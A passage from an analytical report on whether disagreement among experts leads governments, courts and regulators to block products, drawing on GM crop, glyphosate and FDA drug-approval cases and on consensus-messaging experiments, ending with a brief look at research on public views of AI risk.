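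In 2002 David Byrne, the European commissioner for health, predicted that a respected, independent European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) would end the rivalry between national authorities over scientific advice. According to van Zwanenberg, the agency's new role made the disputes worse, and Germany, France, Austria and Italy later banned crops that the Commission had approved. A central agency may have been a poor substitute for a network of experts whom each national government already trusted.

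The evidence for Haas's theory is also limited. Haas acknowledges that states have reacted differently to the same expert consensus. Cross (2013) notes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research looked at single cases. Such studies can show experts at work, but not how often governments ignore experts who agree just as firmly. In the ozone case, Sarewitz adds that diplomats were already receptive to cuts before scientists had settled the main questions, and that the chemical company DuPont had invented alternatives to CFCs. Those conditions might have produced a treaty even if scientists had agreed less.

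### Could political conflict cause the disagreement?

Even if vetoes are more common where experts disagree, the disagreement may not have caused them, because political conflict could produce both. The philosopher Dale Jamieson, whom Sarewitz quotes, wrote that scientific uncertainty is "often a consequence of controversy" rather than its cause.

Political conflict can cause expert disagreement, so the disagreement may not be what leads to vetoes. This problem is most serious for the idea that each side recruits its own experts, because the sides recruit them in response to the conflict. Campaigners and companies pay for studies, and scientists check a paper more closely when its conclusion threatens them. Sometimes the resulting disagreement is false, as when the tobacco industry created doubt about the harms of smoking. But conflict can also expose real uncertainty that people would have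 missed in a calmer debate.

The US Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. For over a decade its researchers estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock, little enough for the site to meet safety standards. The plan was bitterly contested, and under pressure the department dug a tunnel to take samples. Water in the rock contained traces of Cold War bomb tests, so it had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. A group of seven outside experts then put the likely range at 1 to 30 millimetres a year.

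In 2002 Congress nevertheless allowed the department to apply for a licence to build the repository. Sarewitz attributes this to the Republicans' control of government, not to any new agreement among scientists. Politicians had moved towards approval even though uncertainty had grown, the opposite of what we would expect from either recruitment or abstention.

An official who wants to avoid a decision can also seek out expert disagreement by commissioning another study, appointing a second panel or citing a weak dissenting paper. The record would then show disagreement followed by delay, although the wish to delay came first. The European Commission's repeated requests for EFSA to reassess 1507 maize could have served this purpose, but EFSA kept reaching the same conclusion.

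The values explanation is compatible with reverse causation. If people's values lead them both to oppose a product and to favour certain evidence, vetoes and disagreement will occur together without either causing the other. Values may also affect which field experts choose. Someone who worries about human interference with nature may be more likely to train as an ecologist than as a genetic engineer. But the training could equally create the worry, and Sarewitz leaves open which comes first.

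Haas's theory has a similar difficulty, because a lack of political conflict may make it easier for experts to agree. One study that Haas introduces, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters outside the political fight. Governments also sometimes choose advisers to justify a policy they already want, so a consensus among official advisers may follow the policy instead of guiding it.

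Conflict can make disagreement less visible. Sarewitz served on a US National Research Council panel whose draft report on climate change warned that more research might not soon reduce the uncertainty. Reviewers objected, and the panel learned that the council would not publish the report unless the panel removed those passages. The final version did not discuss uncertainty, and the word no longer appeared in the title. Measuring disagreement from official reports alone would have understated it.

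### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different when expert opinion changes.

| Explanation | If experts who agreed that a product was safe become divided | If divided experts come to agree that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Each side recruits experts | More vetoes under either default, with dissenters cited as the reason | Fewer vetoes under either default |
| Undecided officials abstain | More vetoes, but only where the product needs permission | Fewer vetoes, but only where the product needs permission |
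| The dispute is about values | Little change | Little change, but opponents give new reasons |
| Agreed experts steer policy (Haas) | Politics decides, so the result could go either way | Officials increasingly follow the experts |

The most useful comparison would follow one product, with the same evidence and the same divided experts, through two systems, one where it needs permission and one where it is allowed by default. More vetoes in the first system would support the abstention explanation. But legislators may require approval for products they already distrust, so the comparison is more convincing if the law set the default long before anyone proposed the product.

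Voting records can also distinguish abstention from recruitment. If undecided officials abstained, asked for more studies or let deadlines pass, they were probably waiting. If they voted against the product and cited dissenting scientists, the opponents' experts may have persuaded them, or given them an excuse to vote no. Private papers or earlier statements could show which, since officials who promised to block the product before any scientist objected to it did not need scientists to persuade them.

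Disagreement is a more plausible cause of a veto if it appeared in scientific journals before campaigners or politicians took an interest. If it appeared only after a campaign began, the campaign may have caused it or drawn attention to real weaknesses in the evidence. Experiments avoid this problem of reverse causation by telling randomly chosen people that experts agree or disagree, but members of the public in an experiment do not face the pressures ministers do.

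Cases in which experts changed their minds for reasons unrelated to politics would be especially informative. Suppose several governments refused to approve a pesticide, citing scientists' doubts, and a long-planned trial later resolved those doubts. The disagreement probably mattered if the governments then approved the pesticide, but probably did not if they kept the ban and began to talk about farm incomes or corporate power instead.

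## What happened when experts were divided over an approval?

Governments and judges have blocked some products, citing disagreement among experts, but have approved others despite open disagreement. In 2010 an Indian minister stopped a GM aubergine, and in 2024 a Philippine court stopped the same aubergine and a GM rice. The EU has twice renewed its licence for a weedkiller that the World Health Organization's cancer agency considers a probable cause of cancer. When US drug advisers' votes were tied, regulators usually approved the medicine.

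### India's moratorium on Bt brinjal

Like Bt maize, Bt brinjal (aubergine) makes its own insecticidal protein, which protects it from a caterpillar that bores into the shoots and fruit. Mahyco, an Indian seed company linked to Monsanto, developed it with two Indian universities, and it would have been India's first GM food crop. On 14 October 2009 the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, the country's highest body for such approvals, concluded that it was safe to release. But the committee asked the government for a "final view" because the decision had major policy implications, according to *GM Foods* (Lok Sabha, 2010), a ministerial answer to the lower house of parliament.

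Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, then held hearings in seven cities and sought the views of more than 60 scientists in India and abroad. About 8,000 people attended the hearings, and most of them opposed the crop, as Misra reports in *Moratorium on Bt brinjal*. On 9 February 2010 Ramesh overruled the committee and imposed an indefinite moratorium.

In *The humble brinjal's Bt moment?*, Ramesh (2014) later gave four reasons for his moratorium on Bt brinjal, a genetically modified eggplant. No state government supported selling the crop, whichever party was in power. There "appeared to be no overwhelming consensus" among scientists in India or elsewhere. A single multinational might gain control of the seed supply. Ramesh also saw a persuasive case for more tests, under an agreed protocol and an independent regulator.

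Most of the scientific opposition came from outside the committee. Misra names only one dissenter on it, the molecular biologist P. M. Bhargava, who said that developed countries put GM crops through at least 30 tests. India had relied on six or seven, all done by the developer. Foreign scientists, including Séralini, whose rat study came two years later, also found the testing inadequate. M. S. Swaminathan, a plant scientist who had helped lead India's Green Revolution, wanted a study of long-term health effects before any release. So these critics disagreed with the committee mainly about how much proof was enough, and less about what the existing tests had shown.

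Ramesh wrote that a number of the scientists he consulted supported the crop, many others opposed it and some wanted more data. He gave no figures, so readers cannot tell whether a large majority took one side. "Overwhelming" consensus is also a demanding standard, which sixty scientists from several countries would rarely reach on a product that had already become a political issue.

As early as April 2010, Ramesh told parliament that he had imposed the moratorium "in the absence of scientific consensus" and because state governments and others opposed the crop. Since both conditions held at once, the moratorium alone cannot show which mattered more.

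In March 2010 the ministry asked India's six leading academies of science, engineering, medicine and agriculture for a report on GM crops. In September they recommended a limited release of Bt brinjal. Ramesh rejected their advice, according to a Times of India report that GMWatch reposted as *No question of lifting moratorium on Bt Brinjal* (2010). A campaign group had accused the academies of copying from an article by Anand Kumar, a known supporter of the crop. Ramesh said he had wanted the view of the wider scientific community, "not the view of one Anand Kumar".

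The accusation gave him a reason to discount the report, but he went further and ruled out lifting the moratorium, noting that no state had asked him to. If scientific disagreement had been the main obstacle, the support of six academies should at least have reopened the question. The states were still opposed, and that was enough to keep the ban in place. This looks more like a dispute about values and interests than about evidence, although scientists' doubts may have helped turn the states against the crop.

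The moratorium was a politicised veto. Ramesh, an elected minister, refused a crop that the official assessment had cleared, partly because of seed ownership and the states' wishes. He intended the moratorium to last until further studies satisfied both scientists and the public, but no particular finding would have ended it automatically. He wrote that by 2014 India had not even partly achieved any of the three things he had hoped for during the pause: an independent regulator, broader political agreement, and serious thought about public control of the seed industry.

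### The same aubergine in the Philippines

Scientists at the University of the Philippines Los Baños developed a Bt eggplant with the same genetic modification, EE-1, as Bt brinjal. In the Philippines, unlike in India, regulators approved the crop and judges stopped it. The same case covered Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene to reduce vitamin A deficiency. Its state-run developer, PhilRice, points out that food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had cleared the rice in 2018. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow Golden Rice commercially.

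Campaigners had gone to court over the eggplant before. In December 2015 the Supreme Court permanently banned its field trials and struck down the rules that had allowed them. It reversed itself seven months later because the case was moot, since the trials had finished and the government had written new rules. Opponents returned to court in 2022 to challenge the permits for both crops. The petitioners included the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and SEARICE, the group that had objected to corporate control of plant genetic resources.

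The Supreme Court sent the petition to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024), which questioned experts from both sides together. The government's witnesses cited the National Academies' 2016 review and tests showing that Bt eggplant had the same composition as ordinary eggplant. They also described fields in Bangladesh, where growers of Bt eggplant said they had sprayed insecticide only twice, while growers of ordinary eggplant had sprayed hundreds of times. Teodoro Mendoza, an opposing witness, recalled that farmers had reported allergies when walking past fields of Bt maize. Officials had told the farmers to prove the maize was the cause.

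In April 2024 the court revoked the permits. Bautista reports in *CA stops GMO production* that the court held there was "no consensus" among experts on whether the crops were safe or harmful. The court also found that serious and irreversible harm was possible and placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to change the status quo, meaning the government and the developers.

Philippine law gave scientific disagreement unusual weight in this case. When there is no "full scientific certainty" about whether an activity affects the environment, judges in environmental cases must apply the precautionary principle and give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt. Regulators followed different rules, which let them act against a possible harm without a scientific consensus, but under which a lack of consensus "shall not be interpreted as indicating a particular level of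 risk". Regulators and judges could therefore consider the same divided expert opinion and reach opposite decisions without either misreading the science.

The judges also had a reason that did not depend on disagreement about safety. They asked how the government would find out if people who ate the crops fell ill. Witnesses answered that a developer or a consumer could report a problem, and that officials regularly searched the scientific literature. The court concluded that regulators were not actively monitoring compliance with the permits. The court might have objected to this even if every expert had called the crops safe, so the ruling is not clear evidence of the effect of expert disagreement alone. The ruling was also not a politicised veto, because it was made by judges rather than politicians.

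At first the court also froze every new application to test, grow, import or use any GM organism. The petitioners themselves asked for a change, because Philippine livestock farmers depend on imported GM maize and soybean meal. The Inquirer's *CA: Only Bt eggplant, Golden Rice covered by ruling banning GMOs* reports that in August 2024 the court limited its order to those two crops, on the grounds that other applicants had not had a chance to be heard. As in Europe, GM animal feed proved much harder to stop than a new GM crop.

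PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). No judgment had been reported by late 2026. In April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, for commercial growing. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) describes MASIPAG's demand that regulators suspend the approval.

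Supporters of the crops have also been trying to influence how judges treat scientific uncertainty. In autumn 2026, ISAAA, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, held a workshop with the industry association CropLife Philippines (ISAAA, *The Future of Food and Law II*, 2026). Members of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, or their representatives, attended. Participants in an earlier workshop, held with Bayer's crop science business, had called for a "calibrated, risk-based" use of the precautionary principle.

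### A weedkiller that kept its licence

The EU's votes on glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, are a closer comparison to its votes on GM crops. The EU licenses the active ingredients of pesticides for a limited time, and governments vote on renewals under nearly the same committee procedure as for GM crops, with the same qualified majority.

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence of cancer in people and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard to humans. The European Chemicals Agency also decided in 2017 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

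The conflict arose partly because IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask whether it will do so at the doses people encounter. But EFSA also assessed whether glyphosate can cause cancer, and it used different evidence. IARC relied on published research, including studies of complete weedkillers that contain other chemicals. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself and gave weight to unpublished studies from manufacturers. IARC disagreed with both of the EU's official advisers, so refusing to renew the licence on cancer grounds would have been an override, as it would have been for a GM crop.

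Governments twice failed to reach a qualified majority in June 2016, and the Commission extended glyphosate's licence for up to 18 months. By the autumn of 2017 more than a million people had signed a European petition for a ban, and the European Parliament had called for glyphosate to be phased out. On 9 November the standing committee again failed to reach a qualified majority. On 27 November Germany, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, which had abstained earlier in the month, voted in favour, and the appeal committee approved a five-year renewal.

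| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Population share of those in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing 1507 maize, January 2017 | 8 | 13 | 7 | 42.9% | No opinion |
| Renewing glyphosate, 9 November 2017 | 14 | 9 | 5 | about 37% | No opinion |
| Renewing glyphosate, 27 November 2017 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 65.7% | Qualified majority in favour |
| Renewing glyphosate, November 2023 | 17 | 3 | 7 | about 42% | No opinion |

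Governments approved glyphosate, a weedkiller on which expert bodies disagreed, but they had never approved a GM crop at the second stage in the eleven years of votes that Smart and colleagues studied. Of the 13 governments that voted against growing 1507 maize in January 2017, eight supported glyphosate that November: Bulgaria, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Poland, Slovenia and Sweden. Italy supported the maize and opposed glyphosate. If governments had mainly been responding to how far experts agreed, the maize should have been easier to approve.

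The majority depended on Germany, however, which had about 16% of the EU's population. Without its vote, the supporters would have fallen well short of the 65% they needed. Christian Schmidt, the German agriculture minister, voted yes although the environment minister objected, and Chancellor Angela Merkel said afterwards that he had broken the government's rules. If he had followed those rules and abstained, the decision would have gone to the Commission.

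In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency confirmed its view that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. In July 2023 EFSA reported that it had found no critical area of concern, though it noted gaps in the data and a high long-term risk to wild mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses. The appeal committee reached no opinion that November. Only Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against renewal, but Germany, France and Italy abstained, and any two of those three could have given the supporters a qualified majority. The Commission then renewed the licence for ten years.

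Germany changed its vote on glyphosate between 2017 and 2023, although the dispute over whether it causes cancer had not widened. By 2023 Germany had a new coalition government, which included the Greens and had promised to take glyphosate off the market. France moved from opposition to abstention over the same period. National politics explains these shifts more easily than anything the experts had said.

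The 1507 vote is an imperfect comparison, because farmers across Europe already used glyphosate and most had never grown GM maize. The import licence for NK603 maize is a closer match, because that product was also already in use. No body like IARC had contradicted EFSA's advice on NK603, yet its renewal in 2026 followed the same course as glyphosate's in 2023. For products that farmers already relied on, the disagreement over glyphosate made no visible difference to whether the licence was renewed.

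Disagreement among experts may have affected the terms of glyphosate's approval. In 2016 the Commission first proposed renewing the licence for 15 years, the legal maximum, but governments eventually accepted only five. Officials facing divided experts may prefer a shorter licence to a refusal, an effect that counting vetoes would miss. But the petition and Parliament's hostility could also have led to the shorter licence, so it cannot be attributed to IARC's finding alone.

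### When US drug advisers split

Drug approvals in the United States, unlike the crop and pesticide cases, can provide a count of how divided the official advisers were. Before a difficult decision, the FDA can ask a panel of outside doctors and scientists, usually with a few patient, consumer and industry representatives, to vote in public. The agency does not have to follow the vote. Career officials make most of the final decisions, so overriding a panel is seldom a political decision. The best-known exception is the dispute over emergency contraception.

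Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined all 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which FDA panels voted, including those on medical devices. The agency departed from the panel's recommendation in 22% of cases, or about 83. In three-quarters of these it was more restrictive than a panel that had voted favourably, and in the rest it was less restrictive than one that had voted unfavourably. In a logistic regression, departures were more likely when the panel was less united. Media coverage, statements by members of the public and panellists' conflicts of interest were not associated with departures.

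This is the most direct statistical evidence that disagreement and overrides go together. But Zhang and colleagues tested overrides in both directions together, so a divided panel could make the FDA more likely to reject a drug that most advisers supported, more likely to approve one that most opposed, or both. The result on media coverage is open to a similar doubt, because coverage that pushed the agency towards approval in some cases and refusal in others might show no overall effect.

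Later research appeared to contradict the finding that the FDA was stricter than its advisers. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 drug panel meetings from 2010 to 2021. They found that 88% of the FDA's actions matched the vote, and that most departures were approvals after an unfavourable vote. The findings differ mainly because the studies followed cases for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues followed each case for a year, while Daval and colleagues followed all of theirs until 30 November 2022. Daval and colleagues also reported one-year outcomes for new drugs, so the two methods can be compared on the same votes.

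| When measured | Not approved despite a favourable vote | Approved despite an unfavourable vote | Share of departures that were refusals or delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 | 73% |
| 30 November 2022 | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 | 20% |

After a year, the share is almost the same as the three-quarters that Zhang and colleagues reported. (The later totals are smaller because Daval and colleagues left out eight votes that a second panel meeting had superseded.) A longer wait shifts the balance because a company can improve its evidence and apply again, whereas the FDA rarely withdraws a drug it has approved. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 700 days after an unfavourable vote and 74 days after a favourable one. New trial results may have appeared during the longer wait, so some approvals after an unfavourable vote may not have overruled the advisers,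 who had judged weaker evidence.

Most refusals were temporary. Of the 22 favourable votes that had not led to approval within a year, 17 led to it later. When the FDA resists approving a drug, the company can often find out what evidence is missing and supply it. Pioneer could not win approval for 1507 maize this way, because EFSA had already cleared it.

Daval and colleagues found five tied panel votes, the most divided result possible, and the FDA approved the drug, or the new use of it, in four of them. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but they do not suggest that officials treat an even split as a reason to refuse. New drugs, like GM crops, need permission, so if officials kept to the default of no approval when experts disagreed, most of these applications should have failed.

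Several votes in 2025 also fit the pattern that the FDA is more likely to override a panel when the vote is close. In May a panel voted 5–4 against UGN-102, a bladder cancer treatment, and the FDA approved it in June. In July another panel considered Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It voted 5–3 against using the drug with bortezomib and 7–1 against using it with pomalidomide. The FDA approved only the bortezomib combination, for a narrower group of patients. The FDA also followed a panel's 10–1 vote against adding the antipsychotic brexpiprazole to an antidepressant for post-traumatic stress disorder.

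In these cases the overrides led to approval. The pattern has exceptions. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it, and it never approved volanesorsen, which a panel had supported by only 12 votes to eight.

### Cause, excuse or symptom?

Officials may depart from divided panels more often even if the division doesn't influence them. If the FDA behaved like one more panel member, drawn at random from experts with the same spread of opinion, it would side with the minority about 8% of the time after a 12–1 vote (1 in 13) and about 46% of the time after a 7–6 vote (6 in 13). Mixed trial results split the panel and also leave the agency's own reviewers unsure, so the correlation that Zhang and colleagues found would appear even if nobody used disagreement as a reason or an excuse.

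Overriding a divided panel is also a smaller departure from expert advice than overriding a united one. The FDA agreed with four of the nine advisers when it approved UGN-102, but with almost none when it approved aducanumab. A study that counts both approvals as overrides groups a close call with a rejection of expert opinion.

The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to a panel. Daval and colleagues found that the number of panel meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and they cite earlier research that found the share of new drugs reviewed by a panel before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. If officials keep panels for the hardest cases, the votes will exaggerate how often experts disagree about medicines in general. If officials avoid panels that might embarrass them, the votes will leave out some of the sharpest conflicts. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval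 decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, leans towards the second explanation and suggests that the agency avoids calling advisers back before a controversial reversal. But the FDA did call them back in eight cases, and in six of those the panel changed its vote from no to yes.

The Indian and Philippine cases have a different selection problem, because they attracted attention after somebody blocked a product. Approvals that went through despite similar scientific disputes rarely make news. The Manila Bulletin, citing the US Department of Agriculture, reports that the Philippines had approved 225 GM varieties for food, feed, processing or planting by late 2025. Farmers there grew GM maize on 741,000 hectares, although some of the same scientists and campaigners objected to it too. Scientists disagreed about GM crops in general throughout, and the court's order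 applied to only two crops.

The blocked and permitted products differed in other ways that might explain the results. Glyphosate, Philippine GM maize and the GM soybeans that European farmers feed to livestock were already in use when opponents tried to stop them, so stopping them would have caused businesses immediate losses. India's Bt cotton also stayed in the fields after Ramesh stopped Bt brinjal. Bt brinjal and Golden Rice had few or no commercial growers to defend them. Some new medicines have no users either, but patients are waiting for them. Expert disagreement may therefore matter most when a product is new and nobody in particular expects to benefit from it soon.

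Timing can help show whether expert disagreement caused a decision or merely served as an excuse for it. Bhargava had dissented before Ramesh acted, and IARC had published its verdict before governments began to quarrel over glyphosate, so politicians did not create either disagreement after making up their minds. They could still choose how much weight to give it. Ramesh treated a divided scientific community as a reason to refuse approval, then dismissed the academies when they recommended release. Eight European governments rejected a maize that EFSA had cleared, but ten months later they were willing to accept EFSA's judgment on glyphosate over IARC's.

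## Do people want a ban more when they hear that experts disagree?

People who learn that scientists consider GM food safe become slightly less likely to want it banned, but hearing that experts disagree may not make people more likely to want a ban. Few researchers have tested this, and they worked mainly on climate change and other environmental problems, not on products awaiting approval.

### How perceived agreement could change policy

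Most of this research tests the gateway belief model, a theory of how perceived consensus affects political opinion. Suppose a shopper believes that scientists are split over GM food, then reads that nearly all of them consider it safe. According to the model, the shopper raises their estimate of how many scientists agree, then worries less about the food, then sees less need for a ban. In the model, the message affects views on policy only through the earlier steps.

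*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Participants estimated what percentage of scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change, and rated their own belief, worry and support for public action from 0 to 100. Everyone outside the control group then saw a message about the consensus, such as a sentence or a pie chart, and all participants answered again.

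The message raised estimates of expert agreement by 12.8 points. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.12 points in the belief that climate change was happening, 0.15 in the belief that humans caused it and 0.07 in worry. These were in turn associated with more support for action. Multiplying the figures along each path and adding the products gives a total gain in support of about half a point out of 100. Support started at 75, so it had limited room to rise.

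The later steps in the model are also less certain than the first. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a message, but not how much each person's estimate changes, and people who readily change one answer may readily change others. For example, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that consensus messages about vaccination raised perceived agreement by around 10 percentage points. People who perceived more agreement also supported vaccination more, but the experiments gave no evidence that one caused the other.

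### Why beliefs move less than estimates of agreement

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments: 33 on climate change, eight on GM food and two on vaccination. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between the average answers of people who saw the message and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary.

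The average effect (*g*) was 0.55 on perceived consensus but only 0.12 on belief in the fact itself. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the message perceived more agreement than about 71% of those who did not, and believed the fact more firmly than about 55% of them. Both figures would be 50% if the message had no effect. In the seven preregistered experiments that measured belief, whose methods the researchers had fixed in advance, the average effect on belief was only 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero.

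The gap between 0.55 and 0.12 probably arises because most people accept what the message says about scientists but have other reasons for their own beliefs, which one sentence does not outweigh. Another possible explanation is that participants just repeat the number they have read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* tests this for the common message that 97% of climate scientists agree. The message still corrected people's estimates even on the assumption that everyone who answered about 97% was reciting it. Those who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than those who gave another number, which would be odd if they were only repeating it.

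Effects on support for policy are harder to find. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, showed similar messages to 10,527 people. On a scale much like *g*, the standard message moved perceived consensus by 0.47 and beliefs by 0.06 to 0.10. It had no direct effect on support for public action.

### Messages about GM food

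In two online experiments reported in *Applying the Gateway Belief Model to Genetically Modified Food Perceptions* (Dixon, 2016), some participants read that 90% of scientists believe GM foods are safe to eat. They raised their estimates of scientific agreement, but on average their own beliefs did not change. People who already disliked GM food responded less to the message than people who were favourable to it. This limits how far such messages could prevent vetoes, since people who already dislike the food are the most likely to want it banned.

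Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, found a larger effect among psychology students in New Zealand. After one group was told that 97% of food scientists agreed GM food was safe, its average estimate of agreement rose from 57% to 87%. Its belief that the food was safe averaged 4.37 on a seven-point scale, against 4.02 in the control group. But Kerr and Wilson took the 97% from climate research and thought it unlikely to be accurate for GM food. The nearest real figure, Pew's 88%, covers scientists in all fields.

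An experiment in Spain comes closest to the question of vetoes because it asked about a ban. In *When experts matter*, Lyons, Mérola and colleagues (2024) surveyed 5,087 people and found that a message about scientific consensus increased belief that GM organisms are safe and reduced support for banning them. The effects were modest. People with a conspiratorial view of the world held different beliefs about GM organisms from others, but the message affected them no less. No version of the message changed beliefs about vaccines.

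Raising the stated level of agreement made no consistent difference in Spain. People may have responded to hearing that scientists agreed without paying much attention to how many did. If so, a fall in agreement from, say, 95% to 80% might barely change public support for a ban, provided people still heard that there was a consensus.

### When the news is disagreement

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, tested how 1,000 Americans responded to messages about scientific disagreement. Hearing about even a small minority of sceptical scientists made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who had heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes scientists are almost unanimous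 unless told otherwise.

That inference does not fit other topics well. Before seeing any message, van der Linden and colleagues' American respondents guessed on average that 67% of scientists agreed about climate change, and the New Zealand students guessed about 60% for GM food. Mentioning dissent might instead work by drawing people's attention to doubts they had not been thinking about.

Other tests of disagreement found weaker effects. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested how 2,247 Americans responded to research findings described with different kinds of uncertainty. Saying that scientists disagreed had a small negative effect for climate change and none for GM food labelling. Kerr and Wilson told some students that only 63% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. The students' estimates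 of agreement fell from 79% to 67%, but their own belief was no lower than the control group's. Kerr and Wilson also tried the 63% figure for GM food, but students already assumed a similar level of agreement, so they learned nothing new.

Hearing that experts disagree may not have an equal and opposite effect to hearing that they agree. In PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, van der Linden says that misinformation about a consensus has less predictable effects on people's beliefs than accurate information does.

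The Spanish and American results could both fit the idea that expert disagreement makes people favor the default. Agreement that GM food is safe made people less keen to keep it out, and dissent about an environmental danger made people less keen on new rules. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that people want to restrict what seems dangerous and experts slightly affect how dangerous a thing seems. The two explanations make different predictions in only two of four cases.

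| Claim on which experts become divided | Current rule | If disagreement protects the default | If people restrict what seems dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is safe | It needs permission | Less support for permitting it | Less support for permitting it |
| The product is safe | It is already allowed | Less support for a ban | More support for a ban |
| The product is dangerous | It needs permission | Less support for permitting it | More support for permitting it |
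| The product is dangerous | It is already allowed | Less support for a ban | Less support for a ban |

Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment resembles the last row, where both explanations predict the same result. The Spanish experiment is closer to the second row, because the EU had already allowed dozens of GM products onto the market. Expert agreement reduced support for a ban in that experiment, so disagreement would presumably increase it, which favours the explanation based on danger. This evidence is weak, because Lyons and colleagues tested agreement rather than disagreement, and many respondents may not have known what was already on sale.

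Defaults also have their effect mainly when officials abstain, whereas a survey respondent who answers "don't know" does not block anything. Researchers who leave out such answers cannot tell whether expert disagreement makes people hostile to a product or merely unsure about it.

### Do people trust only the experts who suit them?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people judge who counts as an expert partly by whether the expert's conclusions fit the values of their own group. On this theory, called cultural cognition, someone who distrusts industrial farming might hear that 90% of scientists consider GM food safe and decide that those scientists are untrustworthy. Kahan also questions whether laboratory effects persist in real debates, where people hear competing messages and have a social identity to protect.

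Dixon found that opponents of GM food changed their views less, which is consistent with the theory. *The Role of Trust in Communicating Scientific Consensus* (2023) even reports a backfire effect in an experiment on messages about the scientific consensus and the environmental benefits of GM crops.

On climate change, where political identity is stronger, the evidence mostly suggests that messages about scientific consensus don't backfire. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. They accept that conservatives may resent being told what scientists think, but found no overall sign that the messages pushed them the other way. In the 2015 experiment, Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats, perhaps partly because their initial estimates were lower. Većkalov and colleagues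 likewise found larger effects among people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists.

Kahan's doubts about real debates have held up better. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment in which a consensus message alone raised participants' estimates of scientific agreement by 19.7 points. When participants then read a message denying the consensus, the gain shrank to 0.5 points. Warning them about misinformation beforehand preserved between a third and two-thirds of the original gain. Europeans have seen both kinds of message about GM food for years, including Séralini's photographs of rats with tumours. Opponents may be able to cancel most of a consensus message's effect with a credible claim that scientists are divided, even without better evidence.

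The wording of the message may also matter. In an essay on this research, Landrum and Slater report the objection that a percentage alone leaves out how scientists came to agree. Adding an explanation may sometimes help. According to Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*, van Stekelenburg and colleagues told people what "scientific consensus" means before telling them what most scientists think. This corrected beliefs about GM food but was less effective for climate change.

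### What nobody seems to have asked about AI

A short search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that told people AI experts agree or disagree about catastrophic risk and then measured support for a ban. It also found no survey of how much the public thinks AI experts agree. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public's opinions of AI with experts' opinions, but people can differ from experts without knowing it.

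*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports the closest test, in two preregistered experiments. Consensus messages increased perceived agreement, which in turn increased favourable beliefs, hope and support for AI research. The gateway belief model may therefore apply to AI, but these messages promoted the technology, and the experiments measured support for research rather than for blocking a product.

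Other experiments varied what people heard about AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that Americans who read about AI's environmental benefits became less supportive of regulating it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about the risks of AI on 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least. If this result is typical, hearing experts disagree about extinction could change what people believe without leading them to take much action.

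*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate among 89 people at the Harvard event on existential risk rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend, so the rise is weak evidence of how the general public would react.

In a proper experiment, researchers would have to tell participants the truth, so they could not say that AI experts agree on whether a catastrophe is likely. Field's survey found that most experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that the same experts were divided over whether people can control AI. Researchers could randomly assign participants to be told the first finding, the second, both or neither.

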